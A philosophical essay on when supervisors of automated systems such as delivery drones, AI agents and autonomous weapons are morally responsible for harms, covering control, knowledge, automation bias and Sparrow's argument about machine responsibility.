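# The moral responsibility of people who supervise automated systems without sharing the risk

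## Supervisors, machines and the people harmed

In supervised automation, a machine does a task while a person watches and steps in when something goes wrong. The arrangement is familiar from aviation, shipping, medicine and warehousing, and AI agents (software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) have brought it into ordinary office work. The supervisor is often not the person harmed by a mistake. Philosophers therefore ask when the supervisor is morally responsible for what the machine does, whether the machine can bear any of that responsibility, and whether it matters that the supervisor was never in danger.

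Here, a supervisor is a person whose job is to watch an automated system and who can, at least officially, correct or stop it. The affected person is whoever is harmed.

### A drone and a pedestrian

Suppose that a supervisor sits at a desk in an operations centre and follows a delivery drone across a town some miles away. One of its motors begins to fail. The screen shows an alert and a "land now" button, which would bring the drone down in an empty car park. Nobody presses it, and the drone drops onto a pavement and breaks a pedestrian's shoulder. What the supervisor deserves depends on details that this outline leaves open, and the case comes in four versions:

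1. The supervisor sees the alert, understands it and ignores it, because landing would make the delivery late.
2. The alert flashes for thirty seconds while the supervisor reads messages on a phone and does not notice.
3. The alert appears two seconds before the drone falls. The supervisor reaches for the button too late.
4. There is no "land now" button. The drone proposes a landing spot on the pavement and waits, and the screen offers only "approve". If the supervisor does nothing, the drone hovers on its failing motor until it drops anyway. The supervisor presses "approve".

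The setting is fairly realistic. Gunn (2026) reported in *Amazon expanding drone deliveries to 500 cities* in August that Amazon was extending drone delivery to nearly 500 US cities. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final US rule on flights beyond the operator's sight was still under federal review in early December.

Versions three and four also resemble a laboratory task. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten short flights. Ten seconds after a warning sound, six possible actions appeared, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one. Some participants could select any of the six; for others the software greyed out all but four, two or one. Participants could also reject the whole list, but doing so could not save the drone. Faas and colleagues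 call such an option a pseudo-choice, and it is the only kind the supervisor has in version four.

### In, on and out of the loop

A supervisor is usually said to be in the loop if the system acts only after a person approves, on the loop if it acts unless a person steps in, and out of the loop if it acts and no one can step in. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces "human in the loop" to aviation, where the human was there to prevent harm, to autonomous weapons, where the human authorised the grave decisions, and to machine learning, where human feedback was used for training. AI agents now stop to ask their users for permission, which makes the user an overseer as well.

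Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that the spatial picture of a person "in" or "on" the loop hides the importance of what would happen if that person did nothing. A person in the loop is a gate, because the process yields no output without their contribution, while a person on the loop is a switch that can only halt or divert a process that runs by default. For Baum and Laux, the person's causal role changes in kind between "the computer acts if the human approves" and "the human has a limited time to veto", which a well-known scale of automation levels presents as consecutive steps, as if they differed only slightly in degree.

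The supervisor in versions one and two is on the loop by their test, because the drone flies on unless someone lands it. The supervisor in version three has the same formal role, but nobody could step in during the last two seconds of the flight, so the supervisor was then in effect out of the loop. Baum and Laux make a similar point about a car's automatic emergency brake, which acts too fast for anyone to correct it in real time, although a person who can adjust its sensitivity beforehand still has some influence over it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds the label "over the loop" for people who set objectives and review overall performance. The manager who decided how early the drone's alert should sound comes close to that description.

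Version four puts the supervisor in the loop, since the drone will not begin its descent without the supervisor's press. That alone does not show that the supervisor controls anything. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "trivial monitoring" for set-ups in which the person can only let the machine proceed or halt it. Its example is a route planner that shows the driver one route to accept or reject, so that the machine has done all the planning. The driver would decide where the car goes if the planner offered several routes. The paper classes trivial monitoring as "on the loop", whereas Baum and Laux count any compulsory sign-off as "in the loop", so a rule that only demands a human in the loop may mean different things to different engineers. Approval of each decision is in theory the strongest form of control, but *Data Governance for Generative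 and Agentic AI* describes how it decays into rubber-stamping when the decisions come quickly.

A supervisor also differs from a witness. An office worker across the street who sees the drone wobble may have an ordinary duty to shout a warning, but has no duty to monitor the drone and no means of landing it. Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor a process and is in a position to intervene, so as to reduce the risk substantially. A person can meet one of these conditions without the other. A cleaner alone in the operations centre can reach the button but has neither the training nor the assignment, while the supervisor in version three has both but no usable button.

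A job title alone does not meet this standard. Having to click "approve" on every decision does not make someone an overseer in Baum and Laux's sense if they do it without real judgement. Versions three and four are therefore about people who are supervisors in name only, and the hardest disputes about blame concern them.

### Senses of "responsible"

Most lists of the senses of "responsible" go back to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. The Edinburgh Declaration on responsibility for AI, as *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) summarises it, turns them into questions: what made this happen, who must answer for it, who is legally liable, whose duty was it to act, and how trustworthy is this person or organisation? The last question concerns character and can be left aside. For the drone, it helps to split the question of who must answer in two, because owing someone an explanation is different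 from deserving blame.

Causal responsibility is the extent to which a person's conduct made a difference to the outcome, regardless of fault. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, suggest a test known as NESS, on which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. In version two, the set contains the failing motor, the pedestrian's position and thirty seconds of inaction at the desk. If the supervisor had landed the drone in the car park instead, the other conditions would not have sufficed for the injury, so the inaction is a cause. In version three, the motor and the pedestrian's position suffice on their own, so the supervisor's failure to press in time is not a cause. In version four, the press is a cause of the drone's descent onto that pavement.

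A person is blameworthy when blame or resentment is a fitting response to what they did or failed to do. This usually requires control over the outcome, and either awareness of it or a culpable lack of awareness. Version one is the clearest case of blameworthiness. A person can also cause harm without deserving blame. In *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, Duff (2009) imagines a visitor who breaks a valuable vase because a running child knocks the visitor into it. The supervisor in version four may be blameless too, although the supervisor, unlike the visitor, moved on purpose.

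Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position. The supervisor has these duties even when every drone lands safely, so role responsibility requires neither harm nor fault. In version three, the supervisor had a duty to monitor and may have fulfilled it perfectly, but made no difference to what happened. Conversely, a gull that strikes a rotor is a cause of the crash but has no role responsibility.

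Answerability is harder to assign. A person is answerable if others can properly ask them to explain and justify what happened, whether or not they are at fault. In Duff's example, a car owner learns who drove into their car. Ideally, the owner does not blame the driver at once, but does expect an explanation. The driver may offer a justification (the only alternative was to hit a child) or an excuse (the steering failed despite conscientious maintenance). In giving either reply, the driver admits that there was something to answer for. A driver who has neither is open to blame.

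Porter and colleagues make the demand for a person's reasons depend on control and foresight, so on their conditions the supervisor in version three seems to owe the pedestrian no answer. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, hold that a person with a protective role must answer for harms within the scope of that role even when nobody was at fault. The role-based view seems better, because the pedestrian has a fair claim to hear what happened before anyone knows whether the supervisor could have helped, and because the supervisor's answer, "I had two seconds", reveals the real problem.

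Finally, legal liability covers punishment, compensation and court orders, and people can be liable without being to blame. In version two, the supervisor's employer may have to pay for the supervisor's negligence under the doctrine of vicarious liability, even if the company chose and trained its staff carefully. *What's my role?* (2024) notes that vicarious responsibility does not require a causal contribution. Porter and colleagues list causation as a necessary condition of liability, but that condition fits the careless employee better than the employer who pays. People can also be to blame without having committed a particular offence. Duff notes that the English offence of criminal damage requires intention, knowledge or recklessness. If the drone in version two had crushed a parked car instead of a shoulder, the supervisor could have deserved blame for simple carelessness without having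 committed that offence.

### Before and after the crash

Role responsibility is forward-looking, since it covers what the supervisor must guard against during the coming shift. Blameworthiness, answerability and legal liability are backward-looking, since they concern what someone deserves or owes because of a past event. Baum and colleagues adopt Duff's principle that backward-looking responsibility depends on the forward-looking kind and takes its scope from it. If the supervisor's job was to watch for failing motors, the pedestrian may question the supervisor about the motor, but the customer whose parcel contained the wrong shoes must question someone else about that mistake.

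The same principle draws attention to whoever designed the job. Porter and colleagues propose that a duty should be clear, appropriate to its context, practically achievable and free of conflict with the person's other duties. They say it is unrealistic to expect anyone to take over an automated vehicle instantly. A duty to save a drone within two seconds is unrealistic for the same reason. The pedestrian in version three may still question the supervisor first, but the questions that could lead to blame should go to the people who chose the timing of the alert.

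### Two kinds of exposure

Describing the supervisor as "not liable to the negative outcome" is ambiguous. In everyday English, people are liable to an outcome if they stand to suffer it themselves, which is exposure to harm. In legal English, they are liable for an outcome if they face legal consequences for it. This is one form of exposure to sanction, which covers punishment, lawsuits, dismissal and condemnation. A supervisor several miles from a falling drone is not exposed to harm from it but may be very liable legally. Some supervisors are exposed to neither harm nor sanction, such as a contractor abroad whom no court or employer will ever trace.

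The table below adds a column for the capacity for guilt, which means being able to be at fault at all, whether or not one is at fault on this occasion. It also adds a driver inside an automated car for comparison.

| Party | Exposure to harm | Exposure to sanction | Capacity for guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor at a desk | No | Yes | Yes |
| Machine | Damage, but perhaps nothing that it suffers | Modification or deletion, which may not amount to punishment | Disputed |
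| Affected person | Yes | Normally none | Yes, though not at fault here |
| Driver inside an automated car | Yes, in some crashes | Yes | Yes |

The entries for the machine are tentative because philosophers disagree about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes a proposal to hold artificial agents accountable by modifying or deleting them when they behave badly, and the reply that a computer cannot be punished because it cannot suffer.

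The driver's row also needs a qualification. A driver shares the danger of hitting a lorry but hardly any of the danger of hitting a pedestrian. When an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver was inside the vehicle but was about as safe from that collision as someone at a desk. Porter and colleagues write that the driver had certainly been negligent, yet alone carried all the criminal liability despite well-documented engineering failures.

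### How responsibility spreads, and whom it reaches

The supervisor and the manufacturer may each be fully answerable for the same broken shoulder, because responsibility is "not a pie", as Baum and colleagues put it. It is not a fixed quantity to be divided among the supervisor, the machine and the people who built, bought and configured it. Finding fault with the motor therefore does not by itself reduce what the supervisor in version one deserves. Compensation is different, since there is a sum to divide.

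The supervisor is not exposed to the crash but can feel guilt and may face sanctions, which raises the question of why someone can be responsible for a harm that does not reach them. Some people feel that a person with nothing at stake was never really a party to the event, while others feel that anyone who risks only other people's safety ought to be more careful than someone who shares the risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that acting from a distance can weaken a person's sense of responsibility. That finding concerns how responsible people feel, and the supervisor who ignored the alert in version one may feel very little responsibility even if they are to blame.

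## When control and knowledge make a supervisor responsible

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes people as responsible when their relation to their actions and the consequences makes it appropriate to hold them accountable. Philosophers usually require two things for blame, which are power over the outcome (the control condition) and either awareness of it or a culpable lack of awareness (the knowledge condition). The supervisor in version one, who understands the drone's alert and ignores it, meets both conditions. The supervisor in version two lacks the knowledge, and it is doubtful whether the supervisors in versions three and four have control.

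### Control

"Control" can mean steering something or being able to steer it elsewhere. Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, separates the two with the example of a driver who turns right normally, unaware that a steering fault would have sent the car right even if the driver had tried to turn left. The driver has what Fischer calls guidance control, because the driver steers the car, but lacks regulative control, the power to make it go anywhere else. The same is true if an instructor with a second set of controls would have overridden every other turn. Fischer holds that responsibility requires only guidance control.

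Clarke (2011), in *Omissions, Responsibility, and Symmetry*, sets out the full definition of guidance control, which Fischer developed with Mark Ravizza. A person has guidance control of an action if it comes from the person's own "moderately reasons-responsive mechanism". The mechanism is whatever process produced the action, such as ordinary deliberation. Whether it is the person's own depends largely on whether they accept that others may properly hold them responsible for what it produces. The test for moderate responsiveness is to imagine the same process at work in situations where the person has sufficient reason to act otherwise. The person must recognise such reasons, including moral ones, in an understandable pattern, and act on them in at least one of those situations.

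That standard is easy to meet, but a much stricter one would excuse people for being weak-willed or selfish. The supervisor in version one will not delay a parcel for the sake of strangers, but would presumably press the button if the drone were above the supervisor's own child, and one such case is enough to meet the standard.

The second stage of guidance control of a consequence requires the outcome to be sensitive to how the person moves their body. In version one it was, because the drone would have come down in the car park if the supervisor had moved their finger. In version three, the supervisor's reasoning works perfectly and they do move their finger, but the pedestrian's shoulder still breaks.

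### From "did not intervene" to "is to blame"

A supervisor on the loop watches a process that runs unless someone intervenes, so the supervisor usually fails by omission. Under the broad definition of omission that Fischer adopts, all of us are omitting to stop the Earth's rotation, and everyone in the town omitted to land the drone. Only the supervisor's omission calls for an explanation, because only the supervisor had a duty to land it.

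Neglecting a duty does not by itself make someone blameworthy for the harm that follows. Fischer discusses a case by the philosopher Alison McIntyre in which a forest ranger ought to light a backfire to stop an approaching fire, but is too lazy to try. The ranger's fuel has leaked away and the matches are wet, so no attempt could have succeeded. The ranger may well be to blame for not trying, but not for the loss of the forest.

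Clarke turns this into a test, under which a person is responsible for not doing something only if they could have done it had they intended to. Suppose that a man on a beach cannot be bothered to rescue a drowning child, and that sharks would have eaten him if he had tried. He is responsible for his decision, but not for failing to save the child. In a second case there are no sharks, but a hidden scientist would have stopped the man from seriously considering a rescue. The scientist never needed to act. In one sense the man still could not have saved the child, but he would have succeeded if he had intended to, and Clarke and Fischer both hold him responsible. In another of Fischer's cases, the child drowns one second after the man decides not to swim. This is very close to version three, except that the supervisor there did try.

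Clarke and Fischer disagree about a kind of case that is important for automated systems. Suppose that in version one the flight software would have cancelled a "land now" command, but the supervisor never gave one. When Fischer and Ravizza assess an outcome's sensitivity, they assume that no new "triggering events" occur, meaning events that would start their own causal chain towards that outcome. They still hold the man on the beach responsible for not saving the child if a villain stands ready to release sharks from a pen, because the gate in fact stayed shut. Clarke replies that the man would have failed whether a villain opened the gate or an excited shark rammed it, and that such judgements should not depend on whether a person or a machine blocks the way. Clarke's view is more plausible for supervisors, because a command that the software would have cancelled could not have protected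 the pedestrian any more than a dead button could. The supervisor would be to blame for ignoring the alert, and whoever wrote the override would have to explain the injury.

A supervisor who does not intervene is therefore blameworthy for the harm only if they had a duty to act, an available action that would have worked, and a fair chance to see that the action was necessary. This last requirement is the knowledge condition.

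### Knowledge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) uses the example of John, who presses a wall button and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks an arm. For John to be blameworthy, he may need to have been aware of four things: what he was doing, what made it wrong, what could result from it, and that he could do something else. Philosophers disagree about how aware of each he must have been. For example, some think he must have foreseen a broken arm, while others think it is enough that he foresaw harm to someone.

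The more general standard suits supervisors better, since nobody at a desk could predict a specific injury such as a broken shoulder. Timpe (2011), in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, adds that people need only have reason to believe that harm might follow, and that the worse the harm, the less likely it needs to be. In his example, two jugglers in a busy station are equally likely to drop something, but the one juggling glass vials of mustard gas has to pay more attention to the possibility of a slip than the one juggling borrowed watches. Likewise, a supervisor could reasonably leave a faint warning for a minute while an aircraft is over an empty field, but would need to attend to it immediately if the aircraft were over a school playground.

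The supervisor in version two knew none of this because they were looking at a phone. Ignorance normally excuses people, but most philosophers deny that it does when they are to blame for being ignorant. Holly Smith calls an act that leads to this kind of ignorance, such as picking up the phone, a "benighting act".

It is harder to say what makes the benighting act culpable. Michael Zimmerman, Gideon Rosen and others argue that, as with any other act, the supervisor must have been aware of doing wrong. If the supervisor was unaware, any blame must trace back to a still earlier act, and ultimately to something the supervisor did while consciously believing it to be wrong. On this view, a supervisor who thought "I really shouldn't" and then opened the messages would be to blame for the crash, but one who opened them out of habit might not be.

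Most philosophers find this far too lenient, and the encyclopedia describes several replies. One is that the belief need not be conscious. The supervisor knows the rule about phones even when not thinking of it, and can break it despite knowing it. Another is that vices such as laziness or overconfidence can make ignorance culpable, even in someone who does not recognise them as vices.

The boldest reply is that responsibility does not require awareness if the person should and could have been aware, given the evidence, the opportunity and their mental capacities. In George Sher's example, Alessandra leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. A dispute keeps her there for hours and she forgets the dog, which she later finds unconscious. She bears the dog no ill will and did nothing wrong by leaving it for what should have been a few minutes, yet she seems to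 be to blame.

On any of these replies, the supervisor in version two is to blame, because the alert flashed for thirty seconds in front of someone whose job was to look for it. But Sher's view has a weak point. He takes "could have been aware" to mean that the person would have noticed or remembered in an appropriate range of similar situations. Neil Levy objects that Alessandra might very rarely remember the dog in situations like hers, which makes it doubtful that she had the capacity to remember at all. How often dog owners forget is mostly speculation, but psychologists have measured how often people who supervise machines miss things.

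### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

A person may fail the control or knowledge condition when the harm occurs and still be to blame because they met it earlier. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* calls this derivative responsibility, and calls the search for the earlier moment "tracing". The standard example is a drunk driver who may be unable to avoid a pedestrian but was able to avoid getting drunk. The same applies to a supervisor who accepts a shift while exhausted and falls asleep at the desk, or who switches off alerts because they are annoying and then misses a failing motor. Clarke's test for omissions must also allow for derivative responsibility. Someone who releases sharks into a bay so that nobody can rescue a swimmer the next day cannot use the impossibility of rescue as an excuse.

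Manuel Vargas, whom Timpe quotes, makes the main objection to tracing. Tracing requires an earlier moment when the person acted freely and could reasonably have foreseen the outcome, and Vargas argues that many convincing cases of blame contain no such moment. In one of his examples, Jeff makes himself obnoxious at fifteen to attract girls. Decades later, as a manager, he lays off long-serving employees with needless cruelty. He seems blameworthy for this, but no fifteen-year-old could have foreseen it. In another example, Paulina freezes when an alligator approaches her small son. She knew she was afraid of large reptiles and could have had therapy, but when she last considered it she had no children and no reason to think the fear would ever matter.

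John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini reply that the cases are less troublesome than they look, partly because a person need foresee only the general kind of outcome. Jeff at fifteen could foresee that an obnoxious person would treat people badly. Timpe agrees with much of this and thinks that stating the knowledge condition more carefully removes much of the difficulty. In *Tracing the Epistemic Condition* (2017), Matt King explores a more radical solution, in which recklessness or negligence could replace tracing. The exhausted supervisor would then be to blame for recklessly starting the shift, with the injury as its result, and we would not need to explain how someone can be to blame while asleep.

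The objection applies to some supervisors much more than others. It hardly applies to the person who switches off the alerts, since alerts exist to prevent the harm that follows. The exhausted supervisor could also foresee the general danger. A gradual loss of skill is more like Jeff's case. Someone who lets the software land the drone day after day without incident makes a reasonable choice each time, often on the employer's instructions, and may never be in a position to foresee the eventual fumble. A supervisor who freezes in a first real emergency resembles Paulina. But if the same supervisor froze in a training exercise a month earlier and told nobody, the danger was plain at that point.

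### Conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) gives four conditions for a human overseer to actually reduce the risk: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The first two correspond to control and knowledge. Faas and colleagues rely on this connection when they say that a screen full of pseudo-choices produces neither effective oversight nor a responsible overseer.

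The classic control condition already requires some self-control. A supervisor in a blind panic may have a working button and a clear view of the alert and still be unable to use them. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, the process behind the supervisor's actions no longer responds to reasons.

Fitting intentions are necessary for effective oversight but not for moral responsibility. The supervisor in version one has causal power, epistemic access and self-control, and lacks only the intention to protect people on the ground. Lacking that intention makes the oversight ineffective and the supervisor more blameworthy. A company that wants safe drones should therefore check for all four conditions, but a pedestrian judging whether the supervisor is to blame should not accept bad intentions as an excuse.

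Meaningful human control, a standard that Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out in 2018, applies to the machine as well as the person. Baum and colleagues explain its two requirements. Under "tracking", the system's behaviour must vary with the relevant reasons of the relevant people. Under "tracing", at least one person involved in designing or operating the system must understand its capabilities and be in a suitable position to bear moral responsibility for what it does. Unlike Vargas's tracing, described above, which involves finding an earlier time, this kind involves finding a suitable person, who may never have been the supervisor.

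Tracking can fail while the machine seems to work well. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio distinguish reasons close to the action, such as a reason to brake now, from more distant ones, such as a plan to get home safely rather than quickly. A self-driving car might respond to every close reason and still drive in a way that defeats the plan. The drone in version four fails similarly if it avoids every chimney and lamp post but would propose the same patch of pavement whether or not anyone was walking there.

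The framework does not specify whose reasons a system should track, which is a serious gap when the supervisor and the person affected are different people. In version one, the drone flew on because the supervisor wanted the parcel to arrive on time. Its flight closely tracked the supervisor's reasons but not the pedestrian's interest in avoiding injury. Tracking therefore adds something useful to the classic conditions only if the relevant reasons include those of the people affected.

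### How automation weakens both conditions

Some supervisors could never have intervened. Wood and Rebera note in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) that nobody is fast enough to intervene in high-frequency trading. Other supervisors can intervene at first but gradually lose that ability as they work with the machine.

Supervisors tend to lose vigilance first. Baum and colleagues note that attention drifts over time and that anomalies come to seem normal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computing gives an example from the 1980s, when a radiation machine called the Therac-25 massively overdosed six patients, contributing to the deaths of three. One operator testified that the machine produced many cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. She had got used to ignoring them, so she failed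 to notice when the machine was about to deliver an overdose.

Supervisors can lose their skills gradually. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes how people lose abilities they no longer practise, while newcomers who rely on the software may never acquire them. A drone supervisor may recognise an emergency and have working controls, but no longer know how to land the aircraft.

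The third problem is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's alerts or advice despite signs that it is wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues recount a 1992 flight-simulator experiment in which an automated checklist gave pilots wrong advice about which engine to shut down during a fire. Three quarters of them shut down the wrong engine, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. A quarter of the pilots who used a traditional checklist made the same mistake. In a later study, 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in a simulation. On simple tasks, wrong advice from software raised errors of omission by 33.3% and errors of commission by 65.8% compared with having no software. Experience does not reliably prevent automation bias. Wrong advice made radiologists of every experience level less accurate at reading mammograms, and in one study experienced pilots were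 more likely than inexperienced ones to miss problems that the automation had not flagged.

Jovchevski and colleagues divide these errors into weak automation bias, in which people do not check the available evidence, and strong automation bias, in which they have seen contrary evidence and follow the machine anyway. In an experiment that shows the strong kind, 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 cases they replaced their own estimate with a conflicting one from the AI, and in 38 of those 67 their own estimate had been correct. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

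### Whether a known weakness excuses

Jovchevski and colleagues treat weak automation bias in high-stakes work as negligence, because the person ought to have looked for contrary evidence. This holds only if someone trained for the role could find that evidence with proper effort, which the workload or the design of the screen may make impractical. They apply this to reports that Israeli military analysts sometimes spent only seconds approving each target listed by an AI system called Lavender. They conclude that if the analysts had no reasonable time to check, the resulting wrongful killings were not due to automation bias, and the fault lies in using the system that way.

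Jovchevski and colleagues argue that strong automation bias defeats the purpose of having a human present. A person who says "I saw that it looked wrong, but the system is usually right" has given a reason for trusting the machine, but not for what was done to this patient or this pedestrian. The argument seems right when the supervisor has particular grounds for doubt, as in their example of a loan officer who knows that an AI's training data contain few people with irregular incomes but still accepts its rejection of such an applicant. It is less convincing as a criticism of the pathologists. Deferring to the AI improved the estimate in 29 of the 67 cases, and nothing suggests that the experts could have told in advance which cases those would be. Jovchevski and colleagues also accept that deference can be rational when a system reliably outperforms people on something that people cannot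 check.

How common a weakness is does not settle whether it excuses a mistake. If three quarters of trained pilots make the same mistake, Levy's objection to Sher has more force, because it is hard to insist that a particular pilot could have done better when most did not. But most pilots with the traditional checklist did do better when they faced the same kind of fire with the same instruments. Pilots therefore had the capacity to do better, and the automated checklist suppressed it. The comparison partly mitigates the pilot's blame and is strong evidence against the choice of the automated checklist.

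Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer errors of both kinds when they were accountable for their overall performance or accuracy. Accountability for a different part of the task did not help. So automation bias, unlike a seizure, responds to reasons, which is what guidance control requires, and supervisors who succumb to it are not automatically excused. But employers largely supply those reasons, and some give supervisors reasons to defer to the machine, for example by demanding a lengthy written justification from anyone who overrules it. In a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many doubted that risk-assessment tools were reliable but preferred to use them anyway, because doing so reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions.

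The person who designs a supervisor's job often meets the two classic conditions for responsibility, control and knowledge, more clearly than the supervisor does. The designer chooses the number of drones per screen, the length of the shift and the rate of false alarms, and does so calmly and in advance. Vargas's objection is weak here because research on automation bias goes back more than thirty years. An employer who asks one person to watch forty drones through the night can foresee that the person will miss something.

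This does not by itself clear the supervisor of blame, since two people can each be fully to blame. Supervisors are not to blame if they lacked a fair opportunity to do better. If they had one, knowing about a weakness can count against them. Supervisors who know that they stop noticing alerts after three hours, and who can ask for a break without penalty, should ask for one.

### Verdicts on the four versions

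In version one, the supervisor is to blame for the broken shoulder. The decision was responsive to reasons, the button would have worked, and the supervisor understood what the alert meant and what might happen. Thinking about the delivery schedule rather than about right and wrong is no defence, because the supervisor still believed that falling drones hurt people.

The supervisor in version two is also to blame, though less so, because carelessness shows less disregard for the pedestrian than a knowing refusal to act. Thirty seconds was ample time to act, and the supervisor was unaware of the danger because they were on their phone. This verdict depends more on working conditions than the first one does. If the same alert had flashed falsely fifty times that night, the supervisor would be in much the same position as the Therac-25 operator, and most of the criticism should go to whoever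 left the false alarms in place. If the supervisor had been watching other drones instead of reading messages, they might not be to blame at all.

In version three, the supervisor is not to blame for failing to land the drone, because they tried to and could not have done it in two seconds. They could still be to blame for an earlier choice. If alerts had come too late on several previous flights and the supervisor had never reported it, the accident was foreseeable and a report might have prevented it. Otherwise, the inquiry should examine the people who set the timing of the alerts.

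Version four is the least straightforward, because the supervisor does have guidance control of the press. Like Fischer's driver with the faulty steering, the supervisor acts deliberately, and the drone comes down where the supervisor approved. But the supervisor does nothing wrong, because the drone is going to fall in any case and, as far as the supervisor can tell, a guided descent is at least as safe as an uncontrolled one. Blaming them for approving it would make them what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who absorbs the blame for a system that they barely control. The verdict would change if the camera had shown the pedestrian directly beneath the proposed landing spot and nobody beneath the hovering drone. Waiting could not have saved the drone, but it might have given the pedestrian time to walk on, and a supervisor who saw that and pressed "approve" anyway would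 be to blame.

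## Whether the machine can bear part of the responsibility

In versions three and four, the supervisor escaped most of the blame for the broken shoulder, and attention turned to the people who designed the job. But if the drone's software picked the landing spot, perhaps the software deserves some of the blame for picking badly, and perhaps that leaves less for everyone else. The philosopher Robert Sparrow considered both ideas in relation to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007), and much of the later debate consists of replies to him.

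### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow imagines an aircraft, flown by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine knew what it was doing and had its reasons, such as the cost of guarding prisoners or the wish to frighten other troops. A human pilot who did the same would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow asks whom we should try in this case, and his answer is that there is nobody. The argument has six premises:

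1. It is wrong to use a weapon in war if we typically cannot hold anyone justly responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. When an autonomous weapon kills, the only candidates are the programmer, the commanding officer and the machine.
3. If an agent acts autonomously, nobody else is responsible for what it does.
4. An agent is responsible only if it would make sense to punish it.
5. It makes sense to punish an agent only if it can suffer.
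6. No machine in prospect can suffer in the relevant way.

The first premise rests on what we owe to an enemy. Sparrow thinks that killing people when nobody is responsible treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He accepts that accidents happen in war, but objects to weapons that regularly leave nobody responsible.

The third premise is that neither the programmer nor the officer can fairly be held responsible. A careless programmer is to blame, but the case of a careful one is harder. If the manufacturer warned buyers that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the buyers took on that risk. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience may do things that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. He accepts that an officer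 who uses a merely unpredictable weapon is responsible for its errors, just as someone who fires artillery, accepting that some shells will land off target, is responsible when they do. But if the machine really selects its own targets, the officer's orders influence the bombing without determining it, and it would be unfair to punish the officer for the machine's decision.

The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. We could imprison it, dock any wages it had, send shocks through its damage sensors or destroy it. Sparrow denies that any of this would be punishment unless the machine suffered in a way that had a moral claim on us, so that if it turned out to be innocent, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged it and owed it compensation. A machine like that would be a moral person, so there would be little point in sending it to war to spare human soldiers.

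Sparrow compares the machines he has in mind to child soldiers, who make enough of their own decisions to escape their commanders' control but understand too little to be responsible. He did not think the weapons of 2007 had reached this stage.

### Human approval as a temporary remedy

An obvious solution is to have a person approve each attack. The manager of the US Army's robot programme was quick to assure Sparrow that this would happen. Sparrow grants that it would avoid the problem in the short to medium term, but he doubts that it would last, because the pressures that favour automating a weapon also favour removing the person who approves its attacks. Air combat in particular is becoming too fast for human decisions. The communications link between the weapon and its overseer is an easy target. And once one country has weapons that can attack without approval, every other country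 has a powerful incentive to build them too.

Delivery drones don't face signal jamming, but a company that automates flying to save on pilots has a similar reason to save on supervisors. The speed problem also exists outside war, for example in high-frequency trading.

Sparrow adds that keeping the approver may not be enough. He describes software that turns a fighter pilot's radar data into icons marked as friend or foe. The pilot decides whether to fire, but relies on those labels. Sparrow asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if a label is wrong. The control and knowledge conditions suggest that the pilot is to blame only if he or she had a fair chance to notice the mistake. Version four has the same structure, since the supervisor makes the final decision about a landing spot that the software proposed.

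### Whether punishment needs suffering

Punishment has four commonly recognised purposes: stopping the offender from doing further harm, reform, deterrence, and retribution, which means making offenders suffer because they deserve it. Zając argues in *Punishing Robots* that only retribution requires suffering. Switching a weapon off stops it from doing harm, and reprogramming or retraining it serves as reform.

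Deterrence seems harder to achieve, because people avoid crime partly out of fear of how punishment would feel. Zając proposes to replace that fear with carefully worded orders. Suppose an officer orders a machine to clear a house of armed opponents and adds that killing more than three unarmed people will count as failure. The machine then has an incentive to avoid every such death, since each one reduces its margin for the rest of the mission. The officer could instead announce that if any unarmed person dies, the mission will have a 90% chance of being declared a failure. A machine designed to seek a favourable verdict would then kill an unarmed person only if its chance of success would otherwise fall below 10%.

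Zając admits that the limit of three has a loophole. If a house has four rooms with three civilians in each, a machine that has cleared three rooms without a death could throw grenades into the last one and still obey the order. A more basic difficulty is that a person chose the number three. Zając says that if such a rule leads to disproportionate killing, the people who drafted it are to blame. So the better this kind of deterrence works, the more it looks like human control of a machine rather than a way of holding the machine responsible.

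Zając concludes that the lack of retribution is too small a loss to rule out a weapon that might save lives. Countries often give up retribution for the sake of peace, as the Allies did when they granted immunity to Emperor Hirohito. This is a good reason to doubt Sparrow's ban on autonomous weapons, but it does not depend on whether a machine can deserve blame, and so leaves that question open.

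### Whether responsibility needs punishment

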